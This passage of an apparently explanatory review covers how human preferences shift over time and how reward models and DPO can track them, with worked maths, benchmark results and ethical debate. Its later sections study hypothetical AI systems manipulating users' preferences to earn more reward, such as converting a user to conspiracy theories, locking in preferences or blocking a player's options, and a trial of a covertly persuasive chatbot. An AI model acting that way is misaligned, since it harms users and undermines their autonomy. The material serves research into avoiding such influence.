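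Most of the reasons BITE's participants gave involved new information. In those cases, a delayed rating is better evidence of what people originally wanted, but it isn't always a fairer judgement of the AI's advice. A hotel recommendation may have been sensible even if the hotel turned out to be noisy, and someone who knows about the noise may judge the recommendation too harshly. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* acknowledges that its data can't separate better judgement from this hindsight bias.

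The falling appeal of warm chatbots doesn't clearly fit either case. People may have found nothing wrong with the chatbot and still value friendliness as much as before, but enjoy the same jokes less by the twentieth conversation. If so, the score depends on how much of that style the person has recently had, and it should recover after a break. Kirk and colleagues' trial ended with the last conversation, so they couldn't check for a recovery.

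### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

Using an AI for weeks doesn't always change people's minds much, even when the AI is set up to persuade them. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. A second used an ordinary chatbot, and a third used the ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

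Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. These shifts are equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points on a yes-or-no question about the policy. Velez and colleagues conclude that experiments that require people to have a persuasive conversation probably overstate the danger to democracy, since a chatbot can't force its users into one.

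The result measures the effect of giving people such a chatbot, which is smaller than the effect of its arguments if many people never raised the subject. If only one person in ten did, an average shift of 1 point could mean a shift of 10 points among those who heard the arguments. The warm chatbots, by contrast, were warm whatever people talked about. In Shi and colleagues' trial, willingness to confide in an AI rose only in the groups that were free to discuss personal matters or were told to. Counting the arguments each person received would help show whether covert persuasion is weak or just rare. But people who often bring up economic policy probably differ from those who never do, so comparing them would no longer be a randomised test.

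## How can a reward model represent preferences that change?

The simplest way to represent moving preferences is to let the reward model's score depend on the date:

P(A preferred to B at time t) = σ( r(x, A, t) − r(x, B, t) ).

A reward model can represent changing preferences with the dynamic Bradley-Terry model. According to *A Spectral Approach for the Dynamic Bradley-Terry Model* (2023), Fahrmeir and Tutz first applied it in 1994 to sports results, where teams get better or worse between matches. *Right Now, Wrong Then* (Son, Bankes and colleagues, 2025) applied it to training language models.

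### Splitting the score into parts

A date isn't enough if raters differ from each other and move in different directions. For rater i at time t, the score gap between a short and a long reply could be

z = mₜ + uᵢ + dᵢₜ + a·nᵢₜ + g·eᵢₜ.

Here mₜ is the preference that all raters share at date t, uᵢ is the rater's stable departure from it, and dᵢₜ is a departure that drifts over time. The term nᵢₜ is the rater's tenure, and eᵢₜ is exposure, such as the number of short replies the rater has received from a chatbot. The coefficients a and g show how much tenure and exposure change the preference.

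Every term has to describe a preference for something that differs between the two replies. If a rater's tenure added the same amount to both scores, it would cancel out in the comparison. In a full reward model, tenure would instead change the weight on a feature such as reply length.

| Part | One cross-section | A panel | What else it takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared preference | One date only | Every wave | A correction for drop-out |
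| Stable individual part | Mixed with drift and passing moods | Yes | Several comparisons per rater, at three or more waves |
| Drifting individual part | No | Yes | The same |
| Tenure | Mixed with who joined when and who stayed | Mixed with the date if everyone starts together | Random, staggered starts |
| Exposure | Mixed with the tastes that led to it | Still mixed | Random exposure, or a log of its probabilities |

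### Four ways to follow a moving score

A hypothetical dataset covers 100 weeks, with 20 comparisons a week. Raters choose the short reply 40% of the time for the first 80 weeks and 60% of the time after that. The current reward gap is therefore ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, in favour of short replies.

| Data used | Estimated share choosing short | Score gap |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 weeks equally | 44% | −0.24 |
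| Last 40 weeks | 50% | 0 |
| Last 20 weeks | 60% | 0.41 |
| All weeks, with a discount of 0.95 per week | 53% | 0.12 |

Retraining on a recent window of data works best here if the window happens to start when preferences changed. A longer window mixes old and new preferences, and a shorter one leaves less data to train on.

Exponential discounting keeps everything but multiplies a comparison's weight by γ for each week of age. With γ at 0.95, the weights add up to

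1 + 0.95 + 0.95² + … = 1 / (1 − 0.95) = 20,

so the total weight never exceeds that of 20 full weeks, however long the record. The data are still older than this suggests. Their average age is 19 weeks, and 36% of the weight comes from comparisons at least 20 weeks old. In exchange, the estimate is about as precise as one from 39 equally weighted weeks, by the effective-sample-size formula used for drop-out weights.

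A lower discount factor reduces the error from stale data but increases the error from chance. The next table shows the approximate typical error in the gap when the gap moves steadily by 0.002 a week (slow) or 0.01 a week (fast).

| γ | Total weight, in weeks | Average age, in weeks | Error, slow drift | Error, fast drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 5 | 4 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 0.90 | 10 | 9 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
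| 0.95 | 20 | 19 | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| 0.98 | 50 | 49 | 0.11 | 0.49 |

Under steady drift, a 39-week window does exactly as well as a discount of 0.95, because both give the data the same average age and the estimate the same precision. They differ after a sudden change. Twenty weeks later, data from before the change make up 49% of the window but 36% of the discounted total. After 39 weeks, the window contains none of the old data, while the discounted total still contains 14%.

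Change-point detection looks for the date at which splitting the data most improves the fit. In the example, a split after week 80 raises the log-likelihood by about 26, and a gain of about 5 would be enough to rule out chance. The developer can then train on only the later data. The method suits abrupt changes, such as new guidelines or a product launch, better than gradual ones, which it would cut into arbitrary steps. Dropping the earlier data can also be wasteful, since a change in raters' taste for length is no reason to discard their older judgements about accuracy.

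A state-space model explicitly describes how the gap changes over time. In the simplest version, the gap follows a random walk, so each week's gap equals last week's plus a random step. The model tracks a best estimate of the gap and the variance of that estimate, and updates both as data arrive.

Say that last week's estimate was 0.40 with a variance of 0.04, and that the weekly steps have a variance of 0.01. Before seeing this week's data, the model keeps the estimate at 0.40 and raises the variance to 0.05. A gap of 0.40 predicts that raters will choose the short reply 12 times out of 20, but they choose it only 7 times. The 20 choices carry information of 20 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 4.8, so the new variance is 1 / (1/0.05 + 4.8) = 0.04, and the new estimate is

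0.40 + 0.04 × (7 − 12) = 0.20.

The predicted share falls from 60% to 55%. If nobody had rated anything for 20 weeks before this, the variance would have grown to 0.24, and the same seven choices would have moved the estimate to about −0.15.

With a steady flow of data and fairly even choices, this state-space model gives each new week about 20% of the weight, as a discount of 0.8 does. A discount of 0.95 similarly assumes weekly steps of about 0.02. Choosing a discount therefore means guessing how fast preferences change. The state-space model makes that guess explicit, reports its uncertainty, and can use a different speed for each rater or taste.

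Sports statisticians have refined these models for decades. *Pairwise Comparisons with Flexible Time-Dynamics* (2019) points out that the Elo ratings used in chess already track changes in a player's skill in a basic way, because each result adjusts the rating. *A State-Space Perspective on Modelling and Inference for Online Skill Rating* (2023) argues for explicitly modelling how skill changes over time, and *Nonparametric Estimation in the Dynamic Bradley-Terry Model* (2020) gives guarantees that hold even if the Bradley-Terry rule is wrong. Unlike a chess player's single rating, a reward model can have billions of parameters, and tracking a variance for each would be impractical. A developer could instead freeze most of the network and let only the weights on its final features drift.

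### Discounting without a separate reward model

Discounting is the easiest of the four to add to existing training. Son and colleagues added it to direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without first fitting a reward model (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023, *Direct Preference Optimization*).

Their derivation starts from the usual goal of high reward with a penalty of strength λ for straying from the starting model π₀. The language model that best meets this goal is

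π(A | x) = π₀(A | x) · e^(r(x, A)/λ) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. Rearranging gives the reward in terms of the language model:

r(x, A) = λ log( π(A | x) / π₀(A | x) ) + λ log Z(x).

The last term depends on the prompt but not on the answer, so it cancels when the Bradley-Terry formula subtracts one score from the other. Each comparison therefore contributes the loss −log σ(h), with

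h = λ log( π(chosen) / π₀(chosen) ) − λ log( π(rejected) / π₀(rejected) ).

If λ is 0.1 and training has doubled the probability of the chosen answer and halved that of the rejected one, h is 0.1 × log 4, or about 0.14. Training increases h, most strongly for pairs that the language model currently ranks in the wrong order.

For non-stationary DPO, Son and colleagues make the reward at the present time T the target. The starting model and the prompts don't depend on the date, so the same derivation applies, and the only addition is a weight for age:

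Loss = −Σ γ^(T − t − 1) log σ(h).

A comparison from the latest period has a weight of 1, and one from 20 periods earlier has a weight of 0.36. Setting γ to 1 gives ordinary DPO. The loss contains only the current reward, with no estimate of past preferences or of which people changed, so training requires dates but no rater identifiers.

Son and colleagues also prove a bound on how far the trained model falls short of the best one, for a simplified class of models. They assume the true parameters move by at most a known total B over T periods, and set γ = 1 − √(B/(dT)), where d is the number of parameters. The bound then shrinks with the fourth root of the amount of data, so halving it takes 16 times as much data. Standard bounds for preferences that don't drift shrink with the square root, so halving them takes four times as much.

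### Experiments with simulated drift

In the first experiment, an artificial preference with eight parameters stayed fixed for 33 periods, rotated for 33 and then stayed fixed again. The formula for γ gives about 0.94 here, but accuracy on the final preference stayed above 80% for any γ between 0.5 and 0.97. A sliding window could perform as well but was more sensitive to the choice of length, and short windows slowed training.

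The other experiments trained Llama 2 7B, an open language model, on 100 simulated periods.

| Data | Simulated change | Non-stationary DPO compared with ordinary DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Opinion questions on global issues | American answers gradually give way to German, Japanese or Brazilian ones | Above 60% accuracy, against about 55% |
| General chatbot replies | Labels from one reward model give way to another's | Equal when up to 70% of labels change, up to 20 points better when nearly all do |
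| Replies to harmful requests | Labels for helpfulness gradually give way to labels for safety | More than 10 points better |

Telling ordinary DPO the date, by adding it to the prompt, made little difference.

Son and colleagues simulated the drift by switching from one labelling model or country to another, so no individual rater changed their mind. Such a switch reverses many preferences together and in a consistent direction, and the large gains follow almost directly from that. When the labels flip after period 80, ordinary DPO trains on four old labels for every new one and learns the old preference, while a discount of 0.95 gives the new labels 65% of the weight. The gains would be much smaller in a panel where a few per cent of raters change, and in different directions.

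For the data on harmful requests, Son and colleagues also chose γ from the date of the change, which a developer wouldn't know. Their formula gives labels from before a sudden change less than 1% of the weight of the newest ones.

When preferences did not drift, the discounted version matched ordinary DPO on 10,000 comparisons, but perhaps only because the dataset was larger than necessary. Over 100 periods, a discount of 0.95 reduces the effective sample size by about 60%, which would hurt performance most on rare kinds of prompts.

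### Newer methods and real histories

Several later systems adapt to individual users as feedback arrives. If such a system shows people only what it predicts they like, it is unlikely to detect that their preferences have changed. *PREFER* (2026) personalises review summaries. In its test, a simulated reader's interest moves from one aspect of a product to another, and the system adapts with a lag. One version kept selecting material on the old aspect and recovered poorly, while a version that chose partly at random did better. In a simulation for *PEARL* (2026), 75% of users reversed their preferences over three rounds. A method that kept trying different options ended 3.6 points ahead of one that always chose the apparent favourite.

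Other methods aim to keep training on new preferences from erasing old ones that still hold. The survey *Beyond Static Models* (2026) describes CPPO, which reweights training updates to preserve earlier behaviour, and LifeAlign, which stores condensed traces of past preferences.

The age of a preference is a crude guide to whether it still holds. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026) analysed 1,554 sustained interests in records of real user activity. People kept returning to 77% of them, while 13% faded, 1% were brief spikes, and the other 9% are unexplained. Discounting every preference by age would therefore weaken lasting interests as well as faded ones. However, the records show what people engaged with, which isn't quite the same as what they preferred.

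Reward models have difficulty using a person's history. In *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), reward models did worse when given the user's past interactions until researchers trained them for the task. *P-GenRM* (2026), a personalised reward model, draws on a random sample of a user's earlier choices, so it gives recent choices no more weight than older ones. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* proposes a model that infers someone's current reward from a few example choices, which would avoid retraining whenever preferences change.

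*HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models can tell that a user's preference has changed. It represents the reward as R(x, A; uₜ), where uₜ is the user's current state. This state stays constant until a life event, such as a promotion, changes some of the user's preferences. The model sees six months of conversations, in which the user mentions the event but not their new preferences, and then picks the most suitable of five replies. AI models wrote the conversations, so the researchers know the right answer.

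The best of 25 models got 52.8% of the 4,245 questions right, and ten scored below the 20% expected from guessing, partly because the researchers kept only questions that five models answered incorrectly without the history. When models were wrong, they chose the reply that fitted the outdated preference 29% of the time, compared with the 25% expected if errors were spread evenly across the wrong replies. They were only 2.7 points less accurate on changed preferences than on unchanged ones, so most of their errors had other causes.

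A recency window of the ten most recent turns of conversation lowered the best model's accuracy on changed preferences from 52% to 43%. Adding one sentence that stated the change raised the accuracy of GPT-6 Astra by 22 points and of Gemini 4 Argon by 11. It may therefore be better to ask users about their preferences after a major event than to give old data less weight as it ages.

Li and colleagues surveyed 160 people to decide how often events should change preferences in the simulation. The participants rated 52 everyday preferences, such as spicy food or taking risks, on a seven-point scale in seven surveys over 13 weeks. Before a planned event, they also rated six preferences it might affect, then rated them again two weeks later. After 17.5% of 470 events, two to five of the six ratings had moved by at least three points.

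This figure includes noise. If each rating had a 13% chance of jumping three points at random, independently of the others, the same pattern would appear after about 18% of events. The panel also recorded events that participants cancelled or postponed, which could show how much ratings move when the event doesn't happen. Li and colleagues left these out of the estimate.

### A change that comparisons can't show

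If raters' satisfaction with every reply rises by the same amount, their choices stay the same, because choices depend only on differences between scores. More generally, Rafailov and colleagues state that adding any function of the prompt to the reward leaves all preferences unchanged. In a reward model that changes over time, that function can be different at each date.

Analysts therefore have to set the overall level of the scores by convention. *Preference-Based Dynamic Ranking Structure Recognition* (2025), for example, makes the scores add up to one at every date, so if one reply becomes more popular, the scores of the others fall even if people like them as much as before.

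Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, found a real change of this kind on Chatbot Arena, a public website where people compare answers from two anonymous language models. Voters can pick a winner, declare a tie or say that both answers are bad. Chen and colleagues analysed 1.26 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models whose versions never changed. The share of "both are bad" votes averaged 17% across all these votes, and for the same pair it rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. But among votes that picked a winner in 2024, the stronger model's share showed no average monthly change (0.00 points, with a standard error of 0.13). It had fallen in 2023, when there were few votes.

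A reward model trained only on the winners would have missed the change. That does no harm if the model is used to rank replies, because Rafailov and colleagues also prove that the added function doesn't affect the best language model. But it matters if the developer uses a fixed score as the minimum for an acceptable reply, or compares this year's average score with last year's.

The change doesn't seem to come only from new voters. Within the same voter, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.90 points a month, or 1.50 after adjusting for the number of earlier votes. First votes from newcomers, who had no recorded experience on the site, also became harsher, by 1.25 points for each month later that they arrived. However, the data identify voters by network address, which several people can share. Voters also write their own prompts, so a voter who judges the same two models again isn't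 repeating the same comparison. Controls for language, subject and difficulty hardly reduced the trend, but they can't capture everything about a prompt.

Score differences can also drift when the prompts change. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) shows by simulation that a static Bradley-Terry ranking can change completely if some models are removed from the site before the mix of prompts shifts.

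A panel can measure the level by asking at every wave whether each reply in a fixed set is good enough. Chen and colleagues tested a similar correction by estimating the monthly change in "both are bad" votes from pairs that didn't include a given model, then subtracting it from that model's votes. The average trend fell from 1.40 points a month to 0.19.

### Weak preferences or noisy answers?

A Bradley-Terry model also can't distinguish a noisy rater from one with weak preferences. Let κ be a rater's consistency, so that the chance of choosing A is σ(κ × gap). A rater with a gap of 2 and a consistency of 0.5 chooses A 73% of the time, and so does a rater with a gap of 1 and a consistency of 1. If tiredness halves every rater's consistency, the fitted gaps halve, as if the raters' preferences had weakened.

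Repeated items solve part of this problem by showing how often raters change their answers. When 60% of all choices favour the short reply, every rater may have the same slight preference for it, and two answers from the same person will then differ 48% of the time. The same 60% also arises if 66% of raters prefer short replies, 34% prefer long ones and everyone errs 18% of the time, but two answers from the same person will then differ 30% of the time. A single shared model gives a reward gap of 0.41 between the short and long replies in both cases. A personalised model should give everyone a gap of 0.41 in the first case. In the second, it should give 1.52 for raters who prefer short replies and −1.52 for those who prefer long ones.

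Repeating one item can't separate a rater's consistency from the strength of their preference, because the contradiction rate depends on the product of the two, κ × gap. Repeating different kinds of items helps more. If a rater starts to contradict themselves on every kind of pair, including pairs that differ in length and pairs with an obvious factual error, they have probably become careless. If the contradictions increase only on pairs that differ in length, the rater probably cares less about length than before.

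Response times add information to raters' choices. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) uses the drift-diffusion model, in which evidence for one option builds up until it reaches a boundary and the person answers. ("Drift" here means the speed of the build-up, which represents the strength of the preference.) Without response times, this reduces to the Bradley-Terry model. Response times can distinguish two raters who both choose A 73% of the time. One has a strong preference and answers quickly on little evidence, while the other has a preference half as strong, requires twice the evidence and takes four times as long. But the usual model fixes the amount of noise per second, so it can separate a weak preference from caution but not from noise. Response times also include reading time, which depends on the length of the replies.

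### Models of why preferences move

A random walk can follow a preference but can't predict where it will go next. For that, the model needs a reason for the change. *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models* turns three psychological effects into equations. Let p be the user's preferences and v the features of what they have just seen, both as lists of numbers. Mere exposure, the tendency to like what is familiar, moves preferences a fraction k of the way towards the content:

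p(next) = p + k(v − p).

Hedonic adaptation, the fading of pleasure or disappointment, moves them towards a fixed baseline b, whatever the person sees:

p(next) = p + k(b − p).

The third effect, operant conditioning, moves preferences towards content that was better than expected and away from content that was worse. In simulations, this made preferences swing back and forth, which the researchers had not found in the psychological literature.

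The effects would change preferences differently after the same exposure. If someone with a taste for warmth of 0.2 sees only replies with a warmth of 1, and mere exposure closes a tenth of the remaining gap each session (k = 0.1), their taste would rise to 0.90 after 20 sessions. In Kirk and colleagues' four-week trial, however, the advantage of warm chatbots shrank.

Habituation, in which people tire of something they have had a lot of recently, could explain that. One way to write it is

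lead = 0.62 − 0.044h, with h(next) = 0.9h + 1 after a warm session and h(next) = 0.9h after a missed one.

Starting from zero, h reaches 8.8 after 20 warm sessions, and the warm reply's lead falls from 0.62 to 0.23, the change estimated earlier from the trial under an assumed spread of ratings. After a ten-session break, the lead would recover to 0.48, whereas a discounted model and a random walk would both still predict 0.23. Adaptation to a fixed baseline could also fit the decline without predicting any recovery, so only data from after a break can show which model is right.

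Sometimes a person's preference is fixed, but they are still discovering it. In *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019) simulated people choosing repeatedly among four options whose average rewards they didn't know. A robot saw their choices but not the rewards, and decided which option they actually got.

Many preference models assume that people know what they like and occasionally make mistakes when choosing. In simulations, a robot made that assumption about people who were still learning what they liked. For three of the five learning strategies, its estimates of the rewards after seeing five choices were worse than if it had seen none. When people usually chose whatever had worked best so far, a robot with the correct model of their learning increased their reward by 2.1 points over 50 rounds, while the robot that assumed they knew their tastes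 reduced it by 4.0. Assuming the wrong kind of learning could also do harm. Nobody has tested these models on real people.

Discounting early choices makes sense for raters who are still learning, even if their tastes never change. But it doesn't fully solve the problem, because someone who had one bad experience with short replies may never choose them again, and their latest choices would then be as misleading as their first.

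### Testing on a later wave

A developer can compare all these models by training them on early waves and testing how well they predict a later one. In the kidney panel, Keswani and colleagues likewise tested each rater's model on later sessions. The usual practice of holding back a random 10% of comparisons is unsuitable because the training data would include other choices from the same week, so the model could fill in the gaps without predicting later choices. *Jev-DLC* (2026), a method for learning from users' corrections, is stricter and requires the system to finalize each prediction before it receives the feedback.

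The developer should choose γ, or the random walk's speed, on a wave used for neither fitting nor final testing. With four waves, the developer can fit the models on the first two, choose γ on the third and report the results on the fourth. The comparison should include a model with no drift and one trained only on the latest wave. Separate results for returning and new raters would show whether the individual terms help or whether the shared part accounts for all the improvement.

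Noise limits how much a model can gain by tracking changes in preferences. In the earlier example with 10% errors and 2% switching per session, a model that knew everyone's current preference would be right 90% of the time. A model that knew only their original preferences would still be right 88% of the time after one session and 84% after four. Tracking can therefore add at most 2 points after one session and 6 after four, and an estimate that reacts to noise could easily lose that much. Scoring the model's predicted probabilities is a more sensitive test than counting correct predictions, because a model can improve from 55% to 65% confidence without changing which reply it picks.

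Li and colleagues' panel would make a good first test. It was surveyed seven times, and 87% of its members work in data annotation or AI training, so they resemble the people who rate chatbot replies. They rated foods, habits and values rather than replies, and the data include only people who completed every survey. But they also predicted their own future ratings, so researchers could fit a model to the first five surveys and compare its predictions for the last two with the participants' own.

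## Should a reward model follow people's changing preferences or their stable ones?

A developer with good panel data may be able to show that a group of raters has really changed its mind. The developer must still decide whether to reward the AI for what the raters want now or what they wanted before.

Carroll and colleagues begin their 2024 paper on changing reward functions with the example of Alice, who has health problems. She asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to ignore those instructions and order fast food. The assistant must either break an instruction she gave for exactly this situation or overrule an adult's decision about what she eats.

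### When the reward can change too

Reinforcement learning usually assumes a Markov decision process, in which a system observes the state of the world, acts, and receives a reward from one fixed function. The dynamic-reward version has a separate function R_θ for each state of mind θ the person could be in, and the AI can influence θ. Sometimes one policy (a rule for choosing actions) is best according to every function. If not, the developer has to decide which function to use to score each moment, and Carroll and colleagues call the problem "normatively ambiguous".

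In their main example, Bob's AI can either show him conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them makes him a conspiracy theorist by the next step, and doing nothing returns him to his original self.

| | AI does nothing | AI shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Score from the original Bob | 10 | −100 |
| Score from the converted Bob | −100 | 100 |

Suppose the developer scores each step by the preferences Bob has at that step. An AI that does nothing for H steps earns 10H. If it shows him conspiracy theories throughout, the original Bob scores the first step and the converted Bob scores the rest, for a total of

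−100 + 100(H − 1).

Over two steps, doing nothing earns a total reward of 20 and converting Bob earns 0. Over three steps, converting him earns 100 and doing nothing earns 30, and over ten steps the totals are 800 and 100. A system that plans at least three steps ahead will therefore convert Bob against his original wishes. Carroll and colleagues prove more generally that, in a simple class of problems where preferences can switch only once, a system that plans far enough ahead will cause the switch if it could earn a higher average reward afterward than it ever could before.

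The developer could instead score every step by Bob's initial preferences. Over ten steps, doing nothing then earns 100 and conversion earns −1,000, so the AI leaves him alone. But if Bob was already a conspiracy theorist when the developer asked about his preferences, the AI will keep feeding him conspiracy theories. If he somehow returned to his earlier views, the best policy would be to convert him again. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in".

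The case for converting Bob also depends on numbers that we can't infer from comparisons. If both of the converted Bob's scores were 100 points lower, at −200 and 0, he would still prefer conspiracy theories by 200 points and make the same choices. But conversion would then earn −100 over ten steps, so the AI should leave him alone. Such a shift doesn't affect how replies are ranked, but it matters here because the AI's actions determine whether the original or the converted Bob does the scoring.

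Carroll and colleagues argue that the original Bob, however much he hated the idea, couldn't settle the matter by giving it a score low enough to outweigh all his later enjoyment. The converted Bob could then raise his scores to reverse the result, and the two could keep adjusting their scores forever.

### Eight objectives and how they fail

Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways to choose the scoring preferences.

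| Objective | Whose preferences score the AI's actions | What happens to the original Bob | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each moment | AI converts him | Rewards making people easier to please |
| Final reward | The person's at the end | AI converts him, even in one step | Earlier objections count for nothing |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | AI leaves him alone | Locks in whatever the person first held |
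| Natural shifts reward | Those the person would have had without the AI | AI leaves him alone | Gives up on improving preferences beyond their natural course, and can still cause harmful influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each moment, but the AI may not alter how they develop | AI leaves him alone | Rules out helpful influence, such as good teaching |
| Myopic reward | The person's now, for the next step only | AI leaves him alone | Ignores later harm and limits what the AI can do |
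| Privileged reward | One set that the developer considers correct | Depends on the set | Somebody has to choose it |
| ParetoUD | Every set the person could have, each with a veto | AI leaves him alone | Often permits nothing at all |

Under the last objective, a policy π must satisfy

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(doing nothing) for every θ,

where EU_θ is the expected total reward by the preferences θ. Among the policies that pass, the AI looks for one that it can't improve for any θ without making it worse for another. For Bob, only doing nothing passes.

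Ignoring changes in preferences doesn't stop the AI from causing them. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case by the philosopher Derek Parfit in which a man named Derek has one greatest ambition, to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. He isn't pursuing it, but his AI could persuade him to. Once he is a poet, he hates it. If the AI is scored by his initial preferences, its best policy is to push him into poetry and keep him there. The best policy is the same under the natural shifts objective, because without the AI he would have kept his ambition.

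A shorter planning horizon isn't a reliable safeguard either. It would protect Bob, since converting him increases reward only from the third step. But clickbait earns reward immediately and reduces the user's trust later, so a recommender that optimizes only one step ahead will choose it.

Existing training methods resemble several of these objectives. Recommenders that use reinforcement learning to maximise clicks over time follow real-time reward. Ordinary RLHF is close to final reward, because raters judge a reply after reading it, so flattery in the reply can raise its score. It also resembles myopic reward if each reply counts as a single step. Training over long simulated conversations with a fixed reward model is closer to initial reward. A therapy chatbot trained this way for someone who at first endorses unhealthy thoughts might encourage those thoughts, even if the person would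 soon have questioned them.

Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight objectives either permit undesirable influence or are too cautious. Their examples are tiny and use rewards the researchers chose themselves, so the examples prove that each objective can fail but not that it often will. The researchers are still cautiously optimistic, because people help each other acceptably without a complete theory of how to do so.

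### Lock-in can look like agreement

Retraining a reward model at every wave may not prevent lock-in, because people may keep expressing preferences that the AI has shaped. This could happen across a whole user base. In the earlier chatbot example, 54% of people chose the warm reply after two warm sessions, compared with 46% after two neutral ones. If a company's first reward model slightly favours warmth, its chatbot will be warm, and the next wave will favour warmth too. The same process would reinforce a slight initial preference for neutral replies. In either case, the company would see a stable majority and conclude that its first model had been right.

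The AI can also lock in a preference by keeping people from trying alternatives. Carroll and colleagues imagine a cooking game in which a player cares about delivering plates but not onions. Delivering one onion would raise the weight the player gives to onions from 0 to 0.5. A robot that maximises the player's initial preferences has a reason to block the player's way to the pot, even when delivering the onion would improve the team's score.

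"Value lock-in" more often refers to advanced AI fixing the values of whole societies. Carroll and colleagues limit their claim to individuals, although the two could overlap if many people use the same system for a long time. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) discusses a related danger, that an AI may alter the preferences it is supposed to serve. As an extreme case, it cites clinical reports of delusions associated with long chatbot conversations. These reports concern changes in belief and are not evidence that ordinary use fixes people's values.

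A company could test for lock-in by randomly assigning a small share of users to a different style of chatbot. If each group came to prefer the style it was given, the company would know that its own chatbot had partly created the majority preference, but it would still have to decide which style to offer.

### Reasons to follow a change, and reasons to resist it

The simplest argument for following people's current preferences is autonomy. People are entitled to change their minds, and an assistant that holds them to last year's views treats them like children. Current preferences can also reflect new information, which corrects ratings that rested on a mistake.

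Some people also change their preferences on purpose. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of practising an art form to appreciate it better. A reward model based on the person's old taste would work against the change they were trying to make.

A reward model that follows every change in people's preferences will also follow changes caused by manipulation, a bad mood or a long shift. People's preferences can also adapt to what is available. A user who has only ever had a curt chatbot may stop wanting a friendly one, and it would be odd to treat that as evidence of what the user likes.

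The same change in raters' answers can be a reason to keep the earlier answers or to follow the later ones, depending on its cause. Keswani and colleagues argue that if raters in the kidney panel came to rely more on one feature because they were tired, developers may want to keep the earlier answers, which took more information into account. If the raters were working out what they cared about, the later answers are the well-formed ones. For raters who keep contradicting themselves, Keswani and colleagues suggest either showing them more cases until their views settle or following their current views while pointing out the contradictions. They conclude that choices alone can't show why someone changed, and that researchers also need to collect people's reasons.

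One common proposal is to aim for informed preferences, meaning what people would want if they knew more. This works well when preferences change because people learn something. But Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that it doesn't help when informed preferences themselves change. A person who used to love excitement and now loves quiet may not have learned anything, and neither preference is better informed.

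### Three compromises

Between following every change in preferences and following none, a developer can follow only the changes that people endorse on reflection, ignore the changes that the AI caused, or keep stable values and current wishes as separate inputs. The table applies these three compromises to a rater who has learned to spot invented references, a user who has tired of a warm chatbot, and Alice.

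| | Rater who has learned | User tired of warmth | Alice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow current preferences | Penalises invented references | Less warmth, even after a break | Orders the food |
| Keep earlier preferences | Still rewards invented references | Too much warmth for now | Refuses |
| Follow endorsed changes | Penalises invented references | Unclear, as the user may have no view | Depends on what she thinks on reflection |
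| Ignore changes the AI caused | May discard the new skill | Too much warmth for now | Refuses if the assistant weakened her goal |
| Keep values and wishes separate | Same values, corrected judgement | Less warmth now, more after a break | Records the conflict without resolving it |

The first compromise relies on people having preferences about their own preferences. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) argues that researchers should study such preferences and distinguish permissible change from manipulation. *Choosing for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew, 2018) describes Giang, who values seriousness and sees joking as a waste of time, but wishes he valued frivolity a little more. If spending time with a witty friend makes him less serious, he will have changed in a way he already wanted.

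Carroll and colleagues describe a rule from research on nudges that accepts an influence if people judge themselves better off afterwards. Bob's conversion would pass that test, but it would fail a stricter rule that requires people to approve both before and after. That rule also blocks some good influence, such as a therapist's advice that a patient resists at first and is later grateful for.

In a panel study, researchers could show raters both their answers to a repeated item and ask which one they stand by. A rater who picks the new answer may have changed their mind or may be correcting an earlier mistake. The developer doesn't need to know which, because the new answer is better evidence of the rater's current view either way. However, a rater the AI has manipulated would also pick the new answer.

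To exclude changes that the AI caused, a developer needs to identify them, and randomised experiments can do this only for groups. In the earlier example, 60% of people liked warmth after a warm first session and 40% after a neutral one. If the warm session made nobody like warmth less, it caused the preference in a third of the people who liked warmth after it, but the data don't show which third. The developer could still correct a pooled reward model by replacing the 54% who chose the warm reply with the neutral group's 46%, which would turn the warm reply's lead of 0.16 into a deficit of 0.16. However, this correction would not remove the neutral chatbot's own influence on people's preferences.

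The larger problem with this compromise is that many of the preference changes an AI causes are good. The rater may have learned to spot invented references by reading hundreds of AI replies. If the developer ignores a user's boredom with warm replies because the chatbot caused it, the chatbot will go on being too warm for that user.

Separate inputs work best for the user who is tired of warmth. Carroll and colleagues doubt that a temporary lack of appetite should count as a preference change, since someone who refuses a second breakfast hasn't stopped liking breakfast. The habituation model described earlier already separates the user's usual taste from recent exposure, and a similar separation would let a developer correct a rater's mistaken judgements without changing the rater's values. A similar model of Alice, though, would contain both a health goal and a wish for fast food, and the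 developer would still need a rule for what the assistant should do.

### Whose preferences count when a person changes?

Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) contrasts two theories of what is rational for someone like Alice. According to the present-aim theory, she should act on the aims she has now and give no special weight to those she will have later, which supports ordering the food. According to the self-interest theory, she should do what is best for her in the long run, even if it conflicts with what she wants now. This probably supports refusing, if her health problems are serious.

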